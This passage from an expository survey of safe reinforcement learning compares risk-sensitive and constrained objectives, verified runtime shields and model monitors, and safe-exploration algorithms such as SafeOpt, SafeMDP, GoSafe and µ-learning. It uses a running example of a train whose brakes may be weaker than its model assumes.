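CVaR covers two kinds of uncertainty in a single number. Rigter and colleagues use the example of an automated taxi that does not know which roads are busy today and cannot predict each traffic light. The taxi can learn about the roads during the day, but the lights stay random, and either can ruin a journey. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant that averages over chance events within each possible environment and applies caution only to uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

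Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises reward while keeping the expected cost of failures below a budget. Colleagues object that this still permits rare catastrophes. For example, if the budget is one overrun per thousand trips, a train that overruns at that rate has about a 63% chance of at least one overrun in a thousand trips.

In the robot experiments, a standard constrained method had the most collisions on the goal task and the second most on the circle task. The comparison favours the filter because it could simulate an action before the robot took it, while the constrained method had to learn from actual collisions.

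A single rule can also come with a proof. Feng and colleagues treat the train's response to its controls as uncertain from the beginning. In their model, the actual acceleration is θ times the commanded acceleration, plus φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield always uses the worst values still possible. If θ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and φ is at most 0.1, full braking is guaranteed to give only 1.7 m/s², and a train travelling at 20 m/s needs 152.8 m of track to be allowed to accelerate. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and show that φ is not positive, the train needs only 137.1 m.

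The inequality stays the same while the numbers in it improve. Each improvement relies on noisy measurements and may be wrong, so the shield deducts that risk from a fixed safety budget, such as one in a million. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its bounds, and the agent continues under the last ones. In four case studies, the shielded agents never crashed, and they learned better policies than agents whose bounds stayed fixed. The guarantee holds only if the real train follows the assumed formula for some values of θ and φ, and a train whose brakes fade as they heat up might not.

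### Where the two views part

Fulton and Platzer can accept much of this. Their car model allows for a bounded disturbance, so they too put uncertainty into the model where they can describe it. Defenders of a single objective can also accept hard limits as a special case. Oh and colleagues point out that their problem is constrained reinforcement learning with a budget of zero.

A zero risk budget works only while some action carries no risk. Within the safety model, the proof identifies such actions. Outside it, every action may carry some risk, so a zero budget would forbid them all even though the train is still moving. The agent then has to accept a risk that it was right to refuse a moment earlier. This need to accept some risk is a better argument for separate rules than the one about void proofs, and it doesn't require the agent to give up its old limits.

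A Bayesian can reply that the risk was never zero, since the proof always depended on a model that might be wrong, and that accounting for this risk from the start would make the jump unnecessary. The reply is sound for any fault the designer has thought of. But if accidents carry a finite penalty, a large enough reward can always justify some chance of one. A controller limited to provably safe actions doesn't make that trade while the model holds.

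Exact Bayesian planning is also usually intractable, whereas the train's guard only requires checking one inequality. Most of the planning algorithms that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reviews use heuristics or approximations. Rigter and colleagues also approximate, because the number of situations their planner must consider grows exponentially. Their method clearly outperformed the alternatives on two test problems, but good results from an approximate method don't guarantee safety.

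The deepest disagreement concerns faults that nobody has listed. Rigter and colleagues prove that maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average against an opponent who can make bad outcomes more likely, multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α at 5%, a 1% chance of weak brakes can count as 20%, but a fault with a probability of zero still counts as zero. Being more cautious about the listed environments therefore does not protect against one missing from the list.

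Suppose a train's Bayesian controller considers braking strengths from 1.5 to 3 m/s², but the real figure is 1 m/s². As slow readings come in, the controller puts more probability on 1.5, the closest value it has. It ends up assigning a high probability to stopping from 20 m/s in 133 m, when the train needs 200 m. More such readings would only raise that probability. The designer could add a hypothesis that something else is wrong, but the controller cannot evaluate an action under that hypothesis without some account of what the action would do. To catch the error, the controller needs a separate test of whether any of its listed models fits the readings, and a rule for what to do if none does.

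## How can a learner tell that it has left its model?

The simplest such test is the model monitor, which checks one transition against one model.

### From a proof to a formula

The monitor checks whether some run of the model leads from the last state to the present one. If one does, the safety proof covers what has just happened, because it covers every run of the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives this check from the model in a proof assistant before the machine starts, so only arithmetic is left to do at runtime.

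Fulton and Platzer illustrate this with a car on a straight road that can either accelerate at rate A or coast. ModelPlex turns the choice between the two actions into an "or" and replaces the equations of motion with their solutions. If the car was at position p with speed v, and t seconds later it is at p⁺ with speed v⁺, the transition passes if one of these lines is true:

- it accelerated, v⁺ = v + At and p⁺ = p + vt + At²/2
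- it coasted, v⁺ = v and p⁺ = p + vt

With A = 1 m/s², a car that accelerates for one second from 20 m/s must reach 21 m/s and travel 20.5 m. If it reaches only 20.9 m/s, neither line is true and the monitor returns false. The controller monitor is simpler because it leaves out the motion. It checks that the chosen acceleration is A or 0 and that choosing it has not changed the position or speed.

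The model monitor can only test the model when the sensors take a reading. Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank whose controller measures the level at least every ε seconds and may choose any inflow up to the remaining room divided by ε. Suppose there is room for 2 litres and the controller measures every 4 seconds, so it lets in 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve delivers 1 litre per second, the tank overflows after 2 seconds, but the next measurement comes after 4. Mitsch and Platzer point out that an engineer can only rule this out by limiting how far the real flow may differ from the commanded flow.

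### Noisy sensors and imperfect brakes

The car's test consists of equations, which readings from a real speedometer will hardly ever satisfy exactly. Suppose the train's speedometer can be off by up to 0.1 m/s. A train that slows from 20 to 18 m/s, exactly as the model predicts, may then produce readings of 20.1 and 17.9, a drop of 2.2 m/s instead of 2. The exact test would fail in nearly every cycle, so JSC would almost never restrict the learner.

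*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) relaxes the test to allow for sensor error. Two readings pass if, for some pair of possible true values within the sensor's error of those readings, the model allows a change from one to the other. For the train, the reading may drop by 1.8 to 2.2 m/s during a second of braking, since the two readings may be off in opposite directions.

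The monitor accepts a transition if at least one possible explanation fits, so the controller has to be safe under every possible explanation. A reading of 20 m/s may mean the train is moving at 20.1 m/s and needs 101 m to stop, so the controller has to keep at least 101 m free instead of 100.

The model can handle imperfect actuators in the same way. If it allows brakes set to 2 m/s² to deliver between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², a transition passes when some braking strength in that range could have produced it. Nobody has to measure the strength directly. The drawback is again a more cautious controller, which must plan for 1.8 m/s².

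Such a tolerance lets small errors add up. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, the model assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed, which is measured with an error of up to 0.1. Two successive readings may therefore differ by 0.2. When the true speed starts to drift, the first two drifting readings pass the test because each is close enough to the one before. The test detects the drift only when a reading differs from the previous one by more than 0.2, so a slower drift could continue undetected indefinitely.

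Their solution, the rolling test, carries forward a range of possible true values and narrows it with each reading. Suppose the train's brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, and the speedometer happens to be exact. The reading drops by 1.9 m/s every second, so the pairwise test never fails. The rolling test starts from the first reading, which puts the initial speed between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. After three seconds the reading is 14.3 m/s, which under the model implies an initial speed of at least 20.2 m/s. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the monitor raises an alarm.

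Mitsch and Platzer also simulated their monitors with random disturbances, for 100 runs of 50 control cycles each. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors on a water tank, about 6 or 7% of the steps that passed should have failed, and a similar share of ordinary steps set off false alarms. In a train simulation, neither figure exceeded 2%. The results for both systems depend on sensor error staying within its stated limit. A speedometer that reads 10% low is off by 2 m/s at 20 m/s, and the guarantee no longer applies.

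### The motorway study

An engineer can measure sensor noise beforehand, but Prebet and colleagues had to deal with a simulator that didn't match its specification. They used a published case study in which a neural network drives a car along one lane of a motorway and must not hit the car in front. The specification describes a braking action, but in the agents supplied with the case study, that action lowered a target speed by one step. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that could directly brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

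Prebet and colleagues' safety model allows the car in front to brake as hard as it can at any moment. The network's car may have weaker brakes, but they always deliver a guaranteed minimum. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, the front car at its maximum and the other at its minimum, they would stop with at least a car's length between their positions. Prebet and colleagues used this invariant to prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip.

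The simulator diverged from this model so often that Prebet and colleagues replaced JSC's model monitor with a test of the invariant. They had to adjust even this weaker test because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, each of which would have switched the shield off.

They then ran the network 1,000 times behind a car that made an emergency stop, always starting from a state in which a crash was avoidable. Without the shield, it crashed in 996 runs. With the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. A simpler safeguard that replaced unsafe actions with a fallback did equally well.

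The network failed so badly because the other cars in its training had hardly ever braked hard. An emergency stop was new to the network, but the safety model already covered it. The experiment is strong evidence that a proof can protect a badly prepared learner while its safety model holds. It provides little evidence about detecting when the model no longer holds, because the car's brakes always delivered the minimum braking that the proof assumed.

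Prebet and colleagues also trained a second network, with many more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but a verification program found 11,059 regions of states in which the network chose an action that the safety model rules out. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

In 181 of the cases in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which should have been impossible according to the proof. The cause was the simulator's time step. If a simulator moves the train through each second at the speed it had when that second began, it calculates a stopping distance from 20 m/s of 20 + 18 + … + 2 = 110 m, instead of 100 m. With steps of a tenth of a second, the result is 101 m. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these crashes disappeared,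 but nearly all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

Whenever the model and the simulator disagreed, they treated the model as correct, but they acknowledge that this will not always be right. A failed monitor shows only that the model and the observations disagree.

### A test for the differences that matter

The strict monitor rejected too much on the motorway, but the invariant test misses weak brakes until the train is close to e. Mitsch and Platzer describe a possible compromise, developed for motions whose equations have no simple solution. Their monitor checks only the properties of the motion that the safety proof relies on, not the exact path.

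For the braking train, the test checks that x + v²/2B never increases. If x is measured from where braking starts, at 20 m/s, the sum begins at 100 m. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s², one second later the train has covered 19.05 m and is moving at 18.1 m/s. The sum has risen to 100.95 m, so the test fails. With brakes of 3 m/s², the sum falls to 90.75 m and the test passes, which is correct because stronger brakes don't invalidate the proof. The test works just as well 500 m from e, where there is still time to act on the result. It would need a tolerance for sensor error.

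### Detectors that learn

All of these tests need a model that somebody has written down, but a learner can also build a detector from its own records. García and Fernández's agent stores the states it has visited and treats a new state as familiar if a stored one is close enough. A learner can also train several models on the same records, each from a different random start, and compare their predictions, which tend to agree where there are many records and differ more where there are few. A single model that attaches a variance to each prediction can also be used to detect unfamiliar states.

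Distance and disagreement both measure how much experience the learner has, so they are much less useful when a familiar state starts to behave differently than when a state is unfamiliar. Suppose five models were trained on last month's journeys, before the brakes wore down. At 20 m/s with 110 m left, the train is close to hundreds of stored states, and all five models predict 18 m/s after a second of braking. Neither detector raises an alarm, though the worn brakes make the prediction wrong. The detectors can also raise needless alarms, for example when the train first runs at 25 m/s, even though the equations of motion hold just as well at that speed.

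To catch the worn brakes, a detector has to compare its prediction with the next reading. Fisac and colleagues' system detected the fan this way, by comparing the predicted forces on the drone with the measured ones.

Learned monitors can also estimate the danger directly, without checking whether a model is right. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for situations like an aircraft about to land while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor receives noisy observations of the vehicles, estimates the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

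One monitor estimates risk using a learned Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another, but it stores each probability as a range. If a vehicle has entered the runway once in five recorded cases, an ordinary model would put the probability at 20%, while this one might put it between 5% and 50%. The monitor uses whichever values in the ranges give the highest risk. The ranges narrow as data arrive, so the monitor is most cautious in situations that are rare in the data.

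Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but still makes mistakes because its observations are noisy. They report error rates as curves across all thresholds, since any single rate depends on where the threshold is set. On the benchmarks small enough to learn well, their monitor missed fewer dangers than the ideal one at every threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which they hid part of the state from the learner. A monitor that used ordinary point estimates did worse. In a task with two robots, it underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. Monitors that learned directly from data, without any Markov model, were even less accurate.

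The method worked less well on larger problems. On a landing task with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal, and on one twice that size the experiments did not finish within 12 hours. The monitor predicts accidents using a learned safety model, so that model needs checking too. The guarantee that the ranges converge on the true probabilities assumes that the learner knows the relevant states and that the system stays the same. A monitor trained before the train's brakes wore out would underestimate the risk afterwards.

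### When the input is an image

So far the train has received its speed and position as numbers. A learner with a camera has to estimate them from images first. In the experiments by Hunt and colleagues, an object detector found the safety-relevant objects in each image, and the controller monitor used their estimated positions. They trained the detector on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background at different places and angles. The detector did not need to recognise objects that affected only the reward.

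The monitor leaves a margin for the detector's assumed position error, ε. Besides following a car, the restricted learner was tested on three other simulated tasks. It took no unsafe actions in any of them, while the same algorithm without the restriction took between 3,733 and 7,500 per task. However, the scenes were simple drawings, and the result depends on the detector's position error staying within ε.

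A detector can miss an object altogether, and ε does not cover that failure. If nobody has trained it on fallen trees, it will report a clear track. A model monitor would not help, because the train would move exactly as predicted until it hit the tree.

Position errors also make it harder to check whether the motion fits the model. If each position may be off by 0.5 m, a speed calculated from two images one second apart may be off by 1 m/s, which is as large as the difference between good brakes and brakes at half strength. Hunt and colleagues left out the model monitor, so their experiments do not show how well one would work on images.

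### False alarms and missed departures

When readings are noisy, an engineer has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. Suppose the train measures its braking once a second, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The table shows the results over ten measurements, about as many as the train takes during one full stop from 20 m/s.

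| Alarm if measured braking is below | Good brakes (2 m/s²): chance of a false alarm | Weak brakes (1.9 m/s²): chance of no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m/s² | 82% | 0.1% |
| 1.8 m/s² | 21% | 18% |
| 1.7 m/s² | 1.3% | 79% |

No threshold gives a low error rate in both columns. Averaging the measurements helps, but it takes sixteen to bring both rates down to about 2%, and by then the train would have stopped or overrun.

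The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets off. If the alarm makes the train brake, the engineer can choose 1.9 m/s² and catch nearly every fault. Under JSC, the same threshold would lift the learner's restriction at least once in 82% of stops with good brakes, so the engineer would have to choose a much less sensitive monitor, which would miss most of the weak brakes. A safe fallback lets the engineer use the more sensitive monitor, which is a further reason to prefer it to free choice.

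### Faults that leave no trace

Even a perfect monitor with perfect sensors tests only what the train has just done. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 140 m left, and its brakes have worn to 1.5 m/s² since it last used them. The safety model still assumes 2 m/s², so it calculates that accelerating requires 130.75 m, and the controller monitor permits the train to accelerate. The engine works normally, so one second later the train is moving at 21 m/s with 119.5 m left, as predicted, and the model monitor passes.

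According to the model, the train now needs 110.25 m to stop, but it actually needs 147 m. The controller monitor no longer permits accelerating, so the train brakes. After a second, its speed is 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 19 m/s. The model monitor's check fails for the first time, but the train can no longer stop before e and passes it at about 9 m/s.

Braking for that second instead of accelerating would have revealed the fault, because the train would have slowed to 18.5 m/s rather than the expected 18. It could still have stopped in time, with 120.75 m left and 114.1 m needed. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because a second of acceleration gives no information about the brakes.

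## Can an agent enlarge its safe set without ever stepping outside it?

The train with worn brakes overran because it first used them too late to act on the result. An early test on open track would have delayed it by a few seconds. Several methods generalise this idea. The agent takes measurements where it is already safe, uses them to certify neighbouring states as safe, and only then enters them. If this always worked, the agent would never have to speculate.

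### A way back

A skier can follow an easy slope unharmed into a valley without a lift and then be stuck there. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to show why an exploring agent needs returnability, the ability to get back at any time, as well as a list of dangers to avoid. They define a way of exploring as safe at level p if, were the agent recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least p. The train's invariant is a simple case in which "home" is a standstill before e.

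This probability has to account for what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the only way home leads through a gate that is either open or locked for good, with equal probability. An agent that averages the two cases plans as if each push had a 50% chance of opening the gate, so it expects to get through eventually, when it actually has a 50% chance of never getting home. An agent can also fail to get home even if it knows a way back exists. If one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a ravine, an agent that can't tell them apart may take the wrong one. Moldovan and Abbeel give small counterexamples of both kinds. They therefore call for a single return policy that reaches the required probability across all the environments the agent considers possible.

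Finding out whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home. It first finds the return policy with the highest bound, then the most useful exploration that keeps the bound at p or above. The agent may miss some safe policies, but it never accepts an unsafe one if its beliefs are right.

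The agent also has to learn about a state before it gets there. This is possible only if a measurement in one state is evidence about another.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) starts with a problem that involves no movement. A doctor is looking for the best setting of an electrical stimulator, and every setting she tries must score at least h. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, needs a seed set with at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the score can change from one setting to another.

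SafeOpt predicts the scores with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that uses the measurements so far to estimate the score of every other setting, with a standard deviation for each estimate. A function called the kernel determines how similar the model expects neighbouring scores to be. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every setting, and keep only the part that overlaps with the setting's previous interval.
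2. Certify a setting s if some certified setting s′ has a lower bound high enough that (lower bound at s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders, which are certified settings where a good enough reading would certify something new.
4. Find the maximisers, which are certified settings that could still turn out to be the best.
5. Among the expanders and maximisers, measure the setting with the widest interval.

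The same rule works for places. Suppose a rover gives each spot a stability score and may only enter spots that score at least 1. Where it stands, the lower bound on the score is 3, and its designer has set L to 0.5 per metre. At a distance of 4 m, the score is at least 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the rule certifies everything up to 4 m away. The rover can drive to the edge and take another reading. If the lower bound there is 2, the rule certifies everything within 2 m of that spot.

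But if the score can really change by 1 per metre, the first reading covers only 2 m. The rule still certifies 4 m, where the score could be as low as −1.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes within a chosen error ε of the best score it can safely reach. The number of measurements in their bound grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it. They tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including film ratings and the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries. It very rarely chose anything below the safety threshold, whereas an unrestricted algorithm soon did.

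### From settings to places

A doctor can switch directly from any stimulator setting to any other, but a rover has to drive across the ground between two locations. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds a returnability requirement to SafeOpt. Its agent, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It adds a state to its safe set only if the state has a certificate, can be reached from the existing set in one step, and has a way back to that set through certified states.

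Moldovan and Abbeel warn that a list of safe states can't define safety in general, because the risk may depend on how often the agent repeats an action. SafeMDP can use such a list because each of its actions has a single, known result. This also means it can discover that a slope is too steep, but not that the rover's wheels have started to slip.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 m map of real Martian terrain. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety limit at 25°. The limit applied only to climbing, so the rover could drive down into a crater without breaking it and then have no permitted way out. A version without the return test soon got stuck. A version without the safety limit crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted a climb that was too steep. The full algorithm, SafeMDP, stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80%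 of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent needs both tests, but it doesn't test the theorem. In the theorem, the width of the confidence intervals depends on a factor β. For a 5% risk of failure and a modest value of 1 for the information term, the formula for β gives about 44,600 after ten measurements. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which makes the intervals about 150 times narrower. They also certified states directly from these intervals, without L, and had to tune the model so that the rover would stay safe and still explore.

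### Expand first, or only where it helps

SafeOpt interleaves enlarging the safe set with searching it for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which does one after the other. StageOpt measures only expanders until the safe set stops growing or a time limit runs out. It then uses an ordinary optimisation method, restricted to the safe set, to look for the best setting.

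Interleaving can find a good setting early, and nobody has to decide when to stop expanding. However, SafeOpt chooses by comparing interval widths, which makes little sense when safety is a pain score from 0 to 10 and benefit is grip strength in newtons. It would use most of its measurements on the quantity with the larger numbers. StageOpt avoids the comparison and can use its first stage just to ask the patient about comfort. But it may use many trials certifying settings that are safe but useless. A patient who drops out during the first stage gets little benefit.

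In simulations where the safety scores varied a tenth as much as the benefit, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best setting sooner. Sui, Zhuang and their co-authors also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. It chose no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks. After about 400 trials, it had found patterns that worked better than the physicians' best choice.

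This was a single patient, and some of the improvement may have come from recovery during those ten weeks. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes the patient's response doesn't change. Safety also depends on this assumption, because both algorithms only narrow their intervals and never withdraw a certificate. If the patient became more sensitive to pain, the old certificates would be as misleading as the train's after its brakes wore down. A new interval that didn't overlap with the old one would be a clear warning, but the published procedures don't handle that case.

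Both algorithms also try to map the whole reachable safe set, even if the agent needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta et al., 2019) addresses this with goal-directed expansion. An ordinary learning algorithm, which may not account for safety, proposes where to go next. If the proposed state has a certificate, the agent goes there. If the state might be safe but has no certificate yet, the agent takes measurements in the safe set that could help certify it. If the data rule the state out, the algorithm proposes another. A rover that has to reach a rock to the east therefore doesn't need to survey the west. But if its next target lies to the west, it has to start expanding the safe set in that direction.

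### Safe regions that don't touch

None of these methods can cross an unsafe gap between two safe regions. Suppose a robot's controller works at low and high settings, but every setting in between makes the robot fall over. If SafeOpt starts from the low settings, it will never find the high ones, even if they are much better.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that a bad controller usually takes a moment to do damage. It first runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, then learns the robot states from which each known setting is safe. Finally, it tries uncertified settings while monitoring the robot's state, and switches to a known controller if the robot reaches the border of the region where that controller can take over. The trial as a whole is certified because this backup takes over while the robot is still inside its safe set. A recovery policy, by contrast,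 may have to start from outside it.

GoSafe was tested on a pendulum kept upright by a motor-driven arm. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 to learn where the backup worked, it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pendulum never fell. In two runs, an algorithm that tolerated failures found a similar controller in 28 and 18 trials, but failed 10 and 7 times. Whether GoSafe's extra trials are worthwhile depends on how harmful a failure would be.

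GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller never brings the robot to the border of the region that the first two stages can certify. Otherwise, the backup interrupts every trial of that controller. The proof also assumes continuous monitoring, but the real system took 50 readings per second, so GoSafe had to switch to the backup before the pendulum reached the border.

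### A faster method from 2026

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. This is a problem for a rover with a small computer. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (September 2026) replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for each cell of a map. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a radius λ, so an update takes the same time however many measurements there have been.

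The safety rules are those of SafeMDP, and the algorithm expands first and optimises afterwards, like StageOpt. The main difference is the error bound. If a cell has n readings within the radius, all with the same weight, its estimate is off by at most

Lλ + (σ/n) √(1 + n) √(2 ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ))

where σ describes the sensor noise, N is the number of cells and δ is the permitted probability of failure. In a test on a 20 by 20 grid, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More readings reduce the noise, but the bound never falls below Lλ = 0.08, because the readings may come from neighbouring cells where the true value differs by that much.

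They also compared the algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Optimisation time | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The saving in computing time is convincing because it follows from the design, but the count of certified states isn't. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of them were unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of different safe cells, and Murali and colleagues don't explain the figure. The version of SNO-MDP they used also stops expanding once its best policy stays inside the safe set, so it would certify fewer states anyway.

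The CoLSafe-MDP paper acknowledges that its method needs more measurements than the competing method. For a rover, driving to another measuring point may well take more time or energy than the method saves on computation.

The choice of L is also questionable. In the Mars test, safety depends on the tangent of the slope, and Murali and colleagues kept the value of 0.08 from their artificial grid. If the ground steepens from 10° to 30° between neighbouring cells, the tangent rises by 0.40, five times the limit. One run without violations doesn't show that the terrain satisfied the assumption.

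### Who checks the smoothness assumption?

The approach doesn't require certificates for distant states in advance, but it depends on a correct L (the limit on how quickly safety can change) and a correct description of the sensor noise. Both are part of the agent's safety model. If either is wrong, the agent may already be speculating when it enters a newly certified state.

SafeOpt's original guarantee also requires an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the chosen kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that nobody knows how to derive such a bound from practical knowledge in realistic cases. As far as they know, every earlier implementation set the interval width by a rule of thumb, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

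To find out how much this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The versions of SafeOpt with a norm bound were allowed a 1% probability of failure. Performance is the score of the final choice, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Algorithm | Never began exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
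|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, rule of thumb | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe in every run. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate was still below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst function more than 13% of runs were unsafe. With an overly cautious norm of 20, SafeOpt never began exploring in two thirds of the runs.

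Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which drops the norm from the safety rule. It certifies a setting using only L and a maximum sensor error E. If the rover reads 3.5 and its sensor is never off by more than 0.5, the true score is at least 3, and the rule again certifies 4 m. The Gaussian process still helps choose what to measure, but mistakes in it can no longer make the agent unsafe. An engineer can relate L and E to things she knows, such as how sensitive a machine is to its settings.

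LoSBO is safer only if those two numbers are right. If the sensor occasionally errs by 2, a reading of 3.5 may mean a true score of 1.5, which guarantees safety only within 1 m. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a real user can't do. They also point out that estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem when every violation matters, because the measurements used to estimate it would already have to be safe.

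Another reply is to do without L altogether. Sui, Gotovos and their co-authors had already suggested certifying settings directly from the confidence intervals. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* takes this route too, on the grounds that the usual way of using smoothness adds another critical parameter. But the intervals depend on the kernel, which contains its own assumption about how far apart two settings can be and still have similar scores. When Fiedler and colleagues set that distance four times too long, SafeOpt made unsafe choices even with the correct norm. (They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function, which can't both be right.)

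A third group of researchers estimates the norm during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a bound that is too high makes the agent overcautious and one that is too low makes it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues still conclude, in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if that safety depends on a numerical norm bound. Two months later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presented an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, with a safety proof for the whole algorithm. The paper also applies the objection to LoSBO, since L and the noise limit are unknown too and L is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

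Any estimate from data needs some assumption about how the unvisited part of the world resembles the visited part. If that assumption is a limit on the rate of change, an engineer can at least sometimes check it, for example from the design of a machine or the physics of a material.

The agent can partly check L itself. If two readings differ by more than L times the distance between them, plus twice the largest possible sensor error, then L is too low. To benefit from this test, the agent should take short steps. Suppose the rover's score is exactly 3, its sensor is nearly perfect, and the score falls by 1 per metre although L is 0.5. After 1 m the rover reads 2 instead of at least 2.5, so it learns that L is wrong while still well above the threshold of 1. If it drives the full 4 m without taking readings, its score ends up at −1. SafeOpt tends to favour the long step, because the widest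 intervals are usually far from earlier measurements.

Short steps help only if the readings start to change before the rover reaches danger. At the top of a cliff, the score may stay at 3 until the last metre, and every reading before that will be consistent with an L of 0.5. The rover then needs a map or some other source of information about the cliff.

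## How can an agent act safely while several models remain possible?

An engineer who doesn't know whether there is a cliff ahead of a rover can describe both cases, prove a controller safe in each, and let the rover take only actions that both proofs allow. The rover then stays away from where the cliff might be until its readings rule the cliff out. Fulton and Platzer turned this idea into an algorithm called µ-learning (model update learning) in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*.

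### A list of proven models

µ-learning starts with a finite list of models. Each has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. A control cycle runs as follows:

1. Apply every model monitor to the last transition, and delete each model whose monitor fails.
2. Let the learner pick from the actions that all the remaining models permit.
3. Take the action and observe the new state.
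4. Let the learner update itself from what happened.

Suppose the train's brakes may deliver 1.6, 2 or 2.5 m/s², and it is moving at 20 m/s with 150 m left. Accelerating for a second and then braking to a stop would take 158.3 m with the weakest brakes, 130.75 m with the middle ones and 108.7 m with the strongest. The weakest brakes would not stop it in time, so the train brakes now. A second later it is moving at 18 m/s with 131 m left, which matches only the 2 m/s² model, so the algorithm deletes the other two. Accelerating for a second and then stopping would now take 108.75 m, so the train may accelerate. If 1.6 m/s² were still possible, the train would have to allow 131.3 m and keep braking.

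The safety theorem requires one model on the list to be accurate. Every transition passes that model's monitor, so the algorithm never deletes the model, and every action the agent takes must satisfy the model's controller monitor. The induction used for JSC therefore applies to that model, even though nobody knows which model is accurate.

The theorem also assumes that there is always at least one action that all the remaining models permit. Braking is such an action for the train, provided the train starts with enough room to stop with the weakest brakes on the list. Other machines may have no such action. If a pedestrian may be about to step into the road and a lorry behind may be too close to stop, one of a car's models could require braking and another could forbid it.

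Deletion is permanent, so a false alarm does more damage here than in JSC. If sensor noise makes the accurate model fail once, that model is deleted and the theorem no longer applies. The environment also has to stay the same. For example, a train's braking on dry track may rule out the weak-brakes model just before the train reaches wet leaves, where that model would be the accurate one.

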